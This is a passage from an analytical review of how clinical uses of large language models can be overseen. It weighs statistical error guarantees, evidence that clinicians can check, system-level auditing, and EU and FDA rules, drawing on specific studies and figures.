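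When Shrestha and Kim set a separate threshold for each kind of entity, the thresholds rejected all of both models' "uncertain" findings, which are those the radiologist hedged with phrases such as "cannot exclude". Only 31% of GPT-4.1's uncertain findings and 44% of Llama's were correct, so sending them all to a person is reasonable. However, the guarantee then holds for these findings only because none are accepted.

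### Why the accepted entities missed the target

At a 10% target, at least 90% of the accepted entities should have been right, but for both models the share was below 88%. Shrestha and Kim didn't use the add-one correction, but that explains almost none of the gap. Based on their figures, about 600 of GPT-4.1's entities and 1,050 of Llama's would have passed the threshold in the calibration half. With that many, the correction lowers the permitted error rate only from 10% to about 9.9%, and the actual error rates on the test half were 12.4% and 13.0%.

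Chance is a better explanation. For GPT-4.1, two random halves could easily differ by 2.4 points. Llama's gap is less likely to arise by chance, but its test half was harder. When nearly all entities were accepted, 84.9% of those in the test half were correct, compared with 86.5% overall, which implies about 88% in the calibration half. This means Shrestha and Kim chose Llama's threshold on the easier half.

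The choice of threshold probably made this worse. The theory that Shrestha and Kim cite applies to losses that can only fall as the threshold becomes stricter. But the error rate among accepted entities can rise, because a stricter threshold removes correct entities along with wrong ones. Searching for the lowest threshold that passes therefore tends to find one where the calibration data happen to contain few errors.

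An FDR guarantee applies to the average over many possible samples, so two misses don't disprove it. But Shrestha and Kim also write that FDR control guarantees a precision of at least $1-\alpha$ among accepted entities, and their results contradict this stronger claim. A hospital that uses one threshold would want the stronger guarantee. To have 90% confidence in a fixed threshold, it would need error rates of at most about 8.3% for GPT-4.1 and 8.8% for Llama in the calibration half, which would mean rejecting more entities.

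Gurram measured this drawback on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 shopping receipts. Only 49% of the fields were correct, so this was a difficult test. The target was again an error rate of 10%, and each row in the table gives results over 40 random splits of the receipts.

| Guarantee | Acceptance rate | Splits in which the error rate exceeded 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average error at most 10% | 21.2% | 35% |
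| 90% confidence for each group of fields, treating fields as independent | 17.1% | 3% |
| Same, adjusted for similar errors within a receipt | 14.0% | 0% |
| 90% confidence, treating each receipt as one unit | 6.0% | 0% |

The adjustment matters because errors cluster. If a model misreads the layout of one receipt, it may get ten fields wrong, and Gurram estimates that this clustering roughly halves the effective number of labelled fields. Radiology reports probably have the same problem. Shrestha and Kim split individual entities at random, so entities from one report could end up in both halves. That makes their test easier than a test on new reports.

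The strictest guarantee in the table is the only one whose assumptions fit the data. Under it, no outputs could be accepted in nearly half the splits, so a hospital with a few hundred labelled documents may not be able to get a useful guarantee of this kind for a model that makes many errors.

### Averages and groups

A guarantee can hold on average and still fail for a group, as it did for the pediatric drug labels. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. The study used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to predict whether patients with acute kidney failure would die in hospital, based on notes from their first day in intensive care. Conformal sets contained the true outcome for 90.4% of patients, just above the 90% target. The figure was 99.7% for patients who died but 81.1% for survivors, because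 the model predicted death for most patients in both groups.

Even average coverage depends on the mix of patients. Before calibrating, the researchers balanced the groups of patients who died and who survived, although only 19.3% of the original patients had died. If coverage within each group stayed the same, overall coverage in the original population would be about 85%.

The opposite imbalance can also occur. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used conventional models to predict deaths in intensive care. With one model, the prediction set included the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so these misses had little effect on the overall figure.

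The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately. If cases are exchangeable within a group, the guarantee holds for that group. At $\alpha=0.10$, each group needs at least nine labelled cases before its sets can exclude anything, and many more for a stable threshold. Separate calibration can also make the sets less informative. When You and colleagues calibrated by predicted risk and outcome together, coverage of deaths rose to 90.8%, but 64% of patients got a set containing both "dies" and "survives". A clinician can't do much with such a set, although it reflects the uncertainty more accurately than the original sets did.

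As with recalibration by group, someone has to define the groups in advance. Testoni and Calixto found that Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, reached 90.1% coverage on exam questions overall but only 86.2% on infectious diseases. Finer groups can't solve this completely, because an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible, as Gurram notes.

### Errors that never receive a score

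FDR control applies only to what the model extracts. On the X-ray reports, GPT-4.1 found 85.6% of the 2,763 entities that physicians had marked, and Llama found 81.8%. GPT-4.1 therefore failed to extract about 400 entities correctly, and Llama about 500. Some of these may have appeared with the wrong label or slightly different wording, but the rest had no score, so no threshold could send them to a reviewer. A model that extracted only one obvious finding from each report could meet a very strict FDR target.

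Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, deal with omissions by scoring the source text as well as the output. Their system checks summaries of medical documents. It flags summary sentences that the source doesn't support and highlights source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. GPT-5-mini provides the scores, and labels from GPT-5 determine the thresholds.

For unsupported sentences, Bedi and colleagues limit the share of summaries that contain at least one unflagged error, using the add-one rule with documents as the unit. Flagging more sentences can never increase this share, as the theory requires. For omissions, they limit the average share of omitted sentences that the system fails to highlight. This requires thresholds for both importance and absence from the summary, which they calibrate together. Calibrating importance alone and then adding an untested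 filter for absence raised the average share of missed omissions to between 19% and 50%, above the 15% target.

With joint calibration, both error rates averaged below 15% on all five document collections. Reviewers had to check only 8% to 24% of the summary sentences for unsupported claims. Checking for omissions took much more work. In long hospital records and research articles, the system highlighted 62% to 72% of the source sentences, so a reviewer would have to read most of the document that the summary was supposed to replace. Even then, the system missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the long documents.

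These guarantees also depend on what GPT-5 labels as an omission. When two clinicians labelled a small sample of doctor-patient conversations, the system failed to highlight 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, so it would meet the 15% target only by the first clinician's labels. Bedi and colleagues point out that a hospital can calibrate on its own clinicians' labels instead, but it would first have to settle such disagreements.

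### When patients or hospitals change

The most serious objection to statistical guarantees is that hospitals rarely have exchangeable data for long. On a second dataset, the calibration of the kidney-disease classifiers in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* collapsed, and their coverage fell from 97% to between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, so a clinician could not have told from the prediction sets that about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

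Changes over time can cause the same problem. The Portuguese coding model's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 74.7% on death certificates from the last six months of 2021. The guarantee would no longer hold for a threshold calibrated on older certificates.

Supporters of guarantees can reply that a hospital should recalibrate on its own cases. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) provides some support. It tested models that used patients' gene activity to predict deaths from sepsis on four groups of patients excluded from training. Coverage varied widely between the groups but came close to the 90% target when the researchers calibrated on labels from the group being tested. Bedi and colleagues likewise require recalibration in each new setting because their thresholds were less reliable on other types and lengths of document.

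Where local labels are scarce, weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patients. If the new hospital has twice the share of patients over 80, for example, each patient over 80 in the calibration set counts for more. This corrects for a different mix of patients as long as similar patients have similar outcomes at both hospitals, but not for differences in what the same words in a note mean.

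Calibrating by group also helps with some differences between hospitals. In one study, You and colleagues set separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement, such as a lab result. Across six tests, this reduced the average gap between target and actual coverage in the worse-off group by a median of 1.9 percentage points. Within individual hospitals, however, the benefit was smaller for all three models, and for one the gap grew slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Part of the reason is that errors cancel in pooled data. If coverage is 84% at one hospital and 96% at another of the same size, the pooled data meet a 90% target even though the first hospital falls 6 points short.

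Adaptive methods keep adjusting the threshold as results come in. Kotte tested one of them on 16 transfers between datasets, none of them medical, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14, as it did with a fixed threshold. This is weak evidence against adaptive methods, because the rule Kotte describes lowers the threshold after too many errors, which lets more outputs through, when it should raise the threshold.

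Kotte also tested a monitor that releases outputs only while the results so far support the target. It approved none of the 16 transfers, and where the target was achievable it released 65% to 97% of outputs. But using the monitor as designed requires checking whether every output was right, including those it withholds, so a hospital would have to do all the checking that the threshold was meant to save. Labelling a random sample takes less work, and it would easily have revealed a fall in coverage as large as the one in the kidney-disease study. With 100 labelled cases, though, a fall from 90% to 85% could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

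## The case for evidence that clinicians can check

A doctor who knows that at most 5% of accepted diagnoses are wrong still can't tell whether the diagnosis on the screen is one of them. A confidence score of 0.93 has the same weakness, because nothing in the patient's record can confirm or refute it. But a doctor can check whether a quoted sentence is in the notes, whether a guideline recommends a drug, or whether anyone did the blood test that a diagnosis requires. On this view, human oversight should be based on evidence that the doctor sees alongside the output.

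*Generating Medical Errors*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that references let doctors and patients verify an AI assessment and guard against invented statements. The FDA applies a similar idea when it asks whether a professional can independently review the basis for a software recommendation.

Quoting the source text works best for extraction, where one highlighted sentence is usually enough. A diagnosis is harder to check this way because quotations can't show what is missing from the record. Two research systems, ConfiDx and MedConf, also try to identify the missing evidence.

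### Comparing the record with diagnostic criteria

Doctors diagnose many diseases by written criteria. One criterion for acute liver failure is that the patient had no cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) beforehand. If the notes don't make clear whether the patient had cirrhosis, the patient may instead have old cirrhosis that has suddenly worsened, which needs different treatment.

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, by Shuang Zhou and colleagues, describes ConfiDx, a model trained to identify gaps in the evidence for a diagnosis. It outputs a proposed diagnosis, the evidence for it, an assessment of whether the clinical notes meet the diagnostic criteria, and a list of any unmet criteria.

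Zhou and colleagues collected criteria for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system from professional associations. They took notes from a Boston hospital, removed the diagnosis from each, and had a group of language models mark the passages that met the criteria. To create uncertain cases, they deleted some of this evidence from half the notes, and experts checked that the deletions hadn't changed the diagnosis. They then trained four open models, each with 70 billion parameters, on 17,057 notes.

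| Models and test notes | Incomplete notes recognized | Explanations of missing evidence that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, same diseases | At most 6% | 2% on average |
| ConfiDx, same diseases | 59% to 66% | 21% to 25% |
| ConfiDx, diseases not in the training data | 47% on average | 14% to 19% |
| ConfiDx, second hospital | 50% on average | 16% on average |

The original models almost never warned that evidence was missing. Judging by the best F1 score among them, about half of their warnings were right, which is no better than guessing when half the notes are incomplete. About three in four warnings from the best version of ConfiDx were right.

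Naming the missing evidence, which is the part a clinician would check, was much harder. ConfiDx got at most a quarter of these explanations right, so a doctor who followed them up would often look for the wrong thing. The incomplete notes were also artificial, made by deleting passages. In practice, evidence is often missing because nobody asked the question or ordered the test, and those notes may look different. Zhou and colleagues also left out diseases without clear criteria, for which this approach has nothing to compare the record with.

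On its own, ConfiDx correctly diagnosed only 26% to 29% of cases of diseases outside its training data. For 200 of these cases, Zhou and colleagues had doctors make a diagnosis, gave it to ConfiDx, and showed the doctors its response. With this help, two specialists working together recognized uncertainty 10.7% better and explained it 26.3% better than doctors working without ConfiDx, but their diagnostic accuracy hardly changed.

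The specialists were wrong in 28 of the 42 cases where their diagnosis differed from ConfiDx's, but in only 10 of the 158 where the two matched. A hospital could use such differences to decide which cases need a second opinion, even when the model's explanation is poor.

### Turning findings into a score

Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, argue that confidence in a diagnosis should depend partly on whether there is enough information to make it. In their system, MedConf, a model first proposes a diagnosis. Software then retrieves 15 relevant passages from medical literature, textbooks and Wikipedia, and the model condenses them into a list of expected symptoms, each with a level of importance. The model marks each symptom as supported by, missing from or contradicted by what the patient reported, then writes a confidence score from 0 to 100.

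In one example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model proposes appendicitis. The fever supports this, but more decisive symptoms are missing, so the score is 30. A doctor who sees the list of findings knows what to ask next, which the score alone would not show. However, the model is told to weigh the findings by importance and writes a number without a fixed formula, so the score is still verbalized confidence, although with better preparation.

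Ren and colleagues tested MedConf with two older models, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1, on 583 cases. They revealed each case in six stages, from a single sentence or exchange to the full information. MedConf's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, and was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than the best alternative listed for each test.

The importance levels seem to matter. Without them, the AUROC for Llama-3.1 on synthetic cases fell from 0.77 to 0.64, slightly below the 0.67 that the model achieved by stating its confidence. However, the main results give 0.72 instead of 0.77 for what appears to be the same test, so the benefit may be smaller.

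In simulated consultations, a model kept questioning a virtual patient until its confidence score passed a threshold, and then gave a diagnosis:

| Score used to decide when to stop | Average number of utterances | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Sampling agreement | 18.0 | 30% |
| Verbalized confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

MedConf matched the accuracy of plain verbalized confidence in much shorter conversations. Even so, nearly two thirds of the diagnoses were wrong.

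MedConf builds a symptom list only for the diagnosis the model has already proposed, which is one reason for caution. For the invented patient with a suspected pulmonary embolism, it could mark breathlessness and chest pain as supported. Both symptoms also occur in pneumonia, but a doctor would not see how well pneumonia fits unless the system built a second list. Ren and colleagues also didn't test whether clinicians make better decisions with these lists.

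### How physicians used cited sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use evidence when the answer may be wrong. They built CORA, an assistant that searches skin-disease guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages its answer is based on. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model.

Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer with up to five cited passages, rated whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

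To separate helpful from harmful reliance, Chanda and colleagues used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often physicians adopt right advice after a wrong first answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice:

$$\mathrm{RAIR}=\frac{\text{switched to the right advice}}{\text{physician wrong at first, advice right}}$$

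$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\text{kept the right answer}}{\text{physician right at first, advice wrong}}$$

Both would ideally be 100%. Someone who always followed the advice would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. The physicians' results were 110 of 171 (64.3%) and 31 of 48 (64.6%), so they did not simply defer to CORA. But both measures depended strongly on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

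| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%). With so few cases, one different decision would change that percentage by more than four points. The 95% confidence interval for how often physicians kept their right answer was 17% to 53% when a citation seemed to support the wrong one, and 79% to 100% when none did. These intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, they probably understate the uncertainty, because they account for repeated decisions by the same physician but not for several physicians facing the same misleading question.

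The study also can't show that the citations caused the difference, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians judged the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already doubted their own answer may have been readier both to see support in a passage and to change their mind. The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, or that reconsidered each question without help, so it is unclear how much of the gain in accuracy came from the evidence.

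Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle this. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, or with no passages.

### Physicians as reviewers of CORA

The published counts also show how well the physicians reviewed CORA's answers. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of these, or about a third. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. If they had accepted every answer from CORA, their accuracy would have been 87.5%, about five percentage points higher than they achieved with its help.

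These were exam-style questions, and the physicians were told not to look anything up, so they might catch more errors in practice. But a catch rate of one third is far below the 85% in the earlier worked example of selective review, so showing evidence to reviewers doesn't guarantee a good review.

The physicians still had good reason to give weight to the citations. Among disagreements in which either CORA or the physician was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when a citation seemed to support it, and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. Physicians will therefore usually benefit from following an answer that a citation seems to support, which makes it hard for them to reject such an answer when it is wrong.

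Perceived support could also help a hospital choose which answers to review. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 questions. For 38 of these, the majority found no supporting citation, and those 38 included 13 of CORA's 24 errors. Used as a two-level confidence score, the majority judgment has an AUROC of about 0.70, in the same range as MedConf's scores. But three physicians must read the sources first, and this method misses the other 11 errors.

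### Citations as a trust signal

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A guideline that recommends isotretinoin for severe acne is a real source and supports the claim that the drug treats severe acne. It does not make the drug suitable for a pregnant patient, because isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects.

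Models often fail before that last step. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found significant limitations in language models' ability to produce trustworthy references. Even when the links were valid, the sources did not always fully support the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a citation that is on topic but doesn't establish the claim may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

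Clinicians treat references as a reason for trust. Doctors interviewed in the United States and the Netherlands for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking references gave them a sense of security. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 356 clinicians to different ways of explaining cancer treatment recommendations. Splitting a recommendation into separate claims, each with a link to a guideline, raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%.

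Trust ratings alone can't show whether an increase in trust was warranted. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations raised non-experts' trust. Information about a model's quality can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain (2024) showed physicians how researchers had validated a conventional prediction model. The physicians then considered the model more reliable, but most could not describe the validation they had just read about.

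*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. The participants were not clinicians, but the result shows that citations don't always make people more likely to accept wrong answers. The effect probably depends a great deal on the quality of the sources and how carefully people read them.

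### Checking claims automatically

Software could check whether a source supports a claim before a clinician sees it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres et al., 2026) tested this on 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, split each answer into separate claims, compared each claim with medical guidelines, and rewrote those it judged false. The procedure improved 50% of the answers and made 7.5% worse. It was right about 85% of the claims it flagged as false, but it found only 46% of all the false claims.

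A newer system had different problems. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then checked the claims against European guidelines. The researchers audited all 606 claims that it rejected on the first pass:

| What the audit found | Rejected claims |
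|---|---|
| Genuine error in the answer | 284 |
| Mistake by the checking model | 235 |
| Difference between sources | 50 |
| Difference between guideline versions | 37 |

More than half of the warnings were therefore false alarms. The claims that passed were more reliable. A physician reviewed 100 of them without knowing the software's verdict, and the estimated error rate was 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. At that rate, an answer with seven such claims would contain at least one error about 20% of the time, if the errors were independent.

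One run of the check found 36% to 41% of the genuine errors the audit had identified, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. The entire project cost about $52, so extra runs are affordable. Automatic correction needs more caution, because it introduced 35% of the genuine errors that the audit found in the final answers.

A label saying that software has verified a claim could also, by itself, make clinicians trust the claim more. If clinicians resist wrong advice less when a citation seems to support it, they may resist it even less when the citation carries such a label. Neither Vladika and colleagues nor Masimov and colleagues measured this. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that warn when the search found little evidence and that distinguish sources that prove an answer from those that only cover the same subject. They also suggest requiring an explicit check before a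 physician changes an answer.

### The time that checking takes

Evidence helps clinicians only if they read it, and reading takes time. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) estimates that a specialist needed about two minutes to judge each answer about cancer care. Reviewing all 2,005 answers would have taken each of the study's two oncologists about 67 hours, so they reviewed a sample of 225. Harder questions take longer. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that its researchers spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers.

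Checking the evidence for 10,000 outputs would take 333 hours at two minutes each. A doctor who already has to think about each diagnosis can spare two minutes, but a hospital coding a large archive of notes would still have to choose which outputs people check. It could send reviewers the outputs with unmet criteria or unsupported claims, but it would then be using those flags as a confidence score and would have to measure how many errors go unflagged, as with any other score.

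## The case for oversight of the whole system, and what regulators require

Whether a tool shows confidence scores or cited evidence, a person still makes the final check, one output at a time. Supporters of system-level oversight think this person can't guarantee that the tool is safe, however good the information on the screen. They want hospitals to keep using scores and reviewers but rely mainly on measures that cover all cases: limiting what the tool may do, testing it before use, auditing samples, tracking what happens to patients, and withdrawing the tool if it performs badly.

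### Why reviewers are a weak last defence

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warns against relying too heavily on human watchfulness to keep AI safe, and suggests ways to design systems that support it. One reason for concern, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), is that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely makes errors, and miss the few that occur. A reviewer reads 49 correct outputs for every wrong one when a model is right 98% of the time, and 99 when it is right 99% of the time. Improving a model can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

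Doctors who disagree with software also take on extra work and legal risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The doctor can accept the tool's output, which could lead to unnecessary care, or override it, which means documenting and justifying the decision not to do a biopsy and accepting liability if the tool was right. The paper argues that this form of oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Christopher Myers, a professor quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), calls the result "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". A confidence score of 0.93 on the thyroid result would probably make it harder to override, even if nobody had tested the score on cysts.

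Other failures are almost impossible to notice one case at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses a hospital sepsis prediction model that had an AUROC of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. According to Sánchez, staff had not noticed in routine use that the model's calibration had deteriorated.

Suppose outputs with a confidence score of 0.90 used to be right 90% of the time but are now right only 80%. A doctor who sees ten of them should expect two errors instead of one. But even at the old accuracy, about a quarter of batches of ten would contain two or more errors, so the doctor has little reason to suspect a change. An auditor who checks 200 should expect 40 errors instead of 20, which is too large a difference to blame on chance.

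### What system-level oversight involves

Limiting tasks means deciding in advance which questions a tool may answer. For example, a hospital could follow Mallick and Roy's advice and use their model only for the fields where it does well, regardless of each answer's score.

Testing before use should include the staff who will work with the tool. Sánchez argues that hospitals need to evaluate the clinician and the system together, because a model's accuracy doesn't automatically carry over to its user. The best evidence that this kind of testing can work comes from breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists:

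| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The cancers that appeared between screening rounds are especially informative because they include some that screening missed. Researchers could count these by following the women over time, even though no score could have been used to send them to a reviewer afterwards. However, MASAI tested image-reading software, not a language model, and it didn't measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

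A single hospital would struggle to monitor the same outcome alone. At the standard rate, 10,000 screened women would have about 18 cancers between screening rounds, but chance alone could produce between about 10 and 26. The rate could therefore rise by a third without the hospital being able to detect it. Hospitals would have to pool their results. For language models, they would also have to record the version and the prompt, since a change to either can alter the outputs.

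Medicine already monitors drugs after approval, which offers a model for overseeing AI. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the JAMA Summit report by Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025), recommends a similar approach for AI tools. According to Stanford Medicine's summary (2025), the report also proposes that developers, clinicians, regulators and patients share responsibility throughout a tool's life.

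Auditing outputs gives results sooner than tracking patient outcomes, and a hospital can decide beforehand what result would make it suspend a tool. Suppose it tolerates errors in 3% of accepted outputs and agrees to suspend the tool if an audit of 200 accepted outputs finds more than 12 errors. At a true error rate of 3%, fewer than 1 in 100 audits would lead to a mistaken suspension. At 10%, more than 95 in 100 would lead to suspension. But if the error rate doubled to 6%, a single audit would miss the change more often than not, so the hospital would need larger or repeated audits to detect it.

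Withdrawing a tool also requires someone with the authority to do so and staff who can still work without it. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before routine AI use and in 22.4% afterwards. A single before-and-after study can't establish that AI caused the decline. But if skills do fade with AI use, a hospital that has used a tool for years may find it hard to stop.

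The main weakness of system-level oversight is that it often detects harm only after patients have suffered it. A doctor who knows that a tool is wrong in 3% of cases also can't tell from that figure which patients to worry about, so hospitals still need a way to direct attention to individual cases.

### Letting software handle some cases alone

If human reviewers add little, a hospital could remove them from some tasks. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to them. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites studies in which newer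 models outperformed physicians in diagnosis and treatment recommendations. Many of these comparisons use written or simulated cases, which leave out much of a doctor's work, such as noticing that a patient looks worse than the notes suggest.

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, is the clearest example of a task already tested without a human reader. In a trial with 900 participants, an autonomous image-reading system detected 87.2% of the people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The system met the FDA's targets for the trial with no specialist checking its readings at the time of screening.

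Suppose a clinic uses such a system on 1,000 people with diabetes, 200 of whom have retinopathy, and refers everyone with a positive result to an eye specialist. The specialist sees about 174 people with the disease and 74 without it. Of the 752 people who aren't referred, about 26 have retinopathy that the system missed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how soon the clinic screens them again and on how many people would otherwise have had no screening.

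With selective review, the model's score for each output determines whether a person checks it, so an error with a high score goes unreviewed. When a clinic assigns a whole task to software, people decide beforehand whether its outputs need review, based on a test in which every participant had a reference diagnosis. The test gives the clinic an estimate of how many cases the software will miss, including those it would miss with high confidence. The clinic doesn't know which patients those are, and the estimate holds only if its patients resemble those in the test. A clinic can combine the two approaches by letting software handle a tested task and sending uncertain cases to a person.

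Many doctors object to giving AI this much independence. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, argues that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and requires human judgment and intuition, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The same article adds that liability rules generally assume a physician remains involved. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) reports 99.9% sensitivity for ChestLink, a system that screens chest X-rays, but still argues for AI as a teammate.

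Whyte's argument is stronger for diagnosis and treatment than for a narrow task such as reading a retinal photograph, where the clinic can measure most of what matters. The liability problem applies to both. If no clinician sees a result, the clinic and the developer have to agree beforehand on who is responsible for a missed case.

### The case for an individual statement of uncertainty

System-level oversight treats each patient as a member of a group. In *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Banerji and colleagues argued that clinical AI tools must convey how uncertain each patient's prediction is. A tool might be right for 95% of patients in a trial but little better than guessing for a woman with an unusual combination of diseases. She and her doctor would want to know that before choosing a treatment, and a later audit reporting a 5% error rate would come too late to help her.

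The need for a statement about the individual patient is real, but a score can't fully meet it, because a hospital can check scores only across many patients. In the earlier example, recalibration gave a score of 0.90 to outputs about newborns that were right only 36% of the time. Giving each newborn's doctor that score would have met the demand for an individual statement but made the decision worse.

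Doctors can more easily check a warning about missing information. For example, the software could warn that the record contains no recent kidney test, or that the validation study included no patients under 18. Both warnings apply to the individual patient, and the doctor can verify them and sometimes order the missing test. They won't reveal errors the model makes when its information is complete and the patient is typical, so the hospital would still have to audit the tool.

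### What the rules require

Tang and Chen write that regulators and professional bodies expect tools to describe calibrated uncertainty and deferral for each case. Their sources include Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which has no such requirement, and an FDA discussion paper, which isn't policy.

| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Is a confidence score required? | Would a score be sufficient? |
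|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Applies to high-risk medical devices from August 2028 | No, unmentioned | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (accuracy and robustness) | Applies to high-risk medical devices from August 2028 | No, unmentioned | No |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Final, but not binding | No, unmentioned | No |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Not policy | No, it sets no requirements | Not applicable |
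| TRIPOD-LLM | Reporting guideline for researchers | Not in a product | No |

#### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system, and the design must help them remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

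A confidence score could help a user interpret an output, but it can't give the user the power to override or stop the system, and it could encourage overreliance. Article 14 doesn't require a person to review every output. It requires a separate check by two people only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Article 26 requires the organization using a high-risk system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties are more consistent with system-level oversight than with reliance on a score.

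As adopted in 2024, Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics they used. This gives a hospital figures for the system as a whole. Those figures could include calibration, but showing users a score for each output would not prove that the system is accurate or robust.

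Neither article applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than originally planned. Other high-risk uses, such as recruitment, have an earlier date of 2 December 2027.

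The obligations could still change before then. During the negotiations, lawmakers considered moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its high-risk rules don't apply directly. The advocacy group Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations attached to it. The final amendment moved machinery but not medical devices, though it lets the Commission limit particular duties under the Act where product law already gives equal protection. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make medical-device law the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

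#### FDA guidance on clinical decision support

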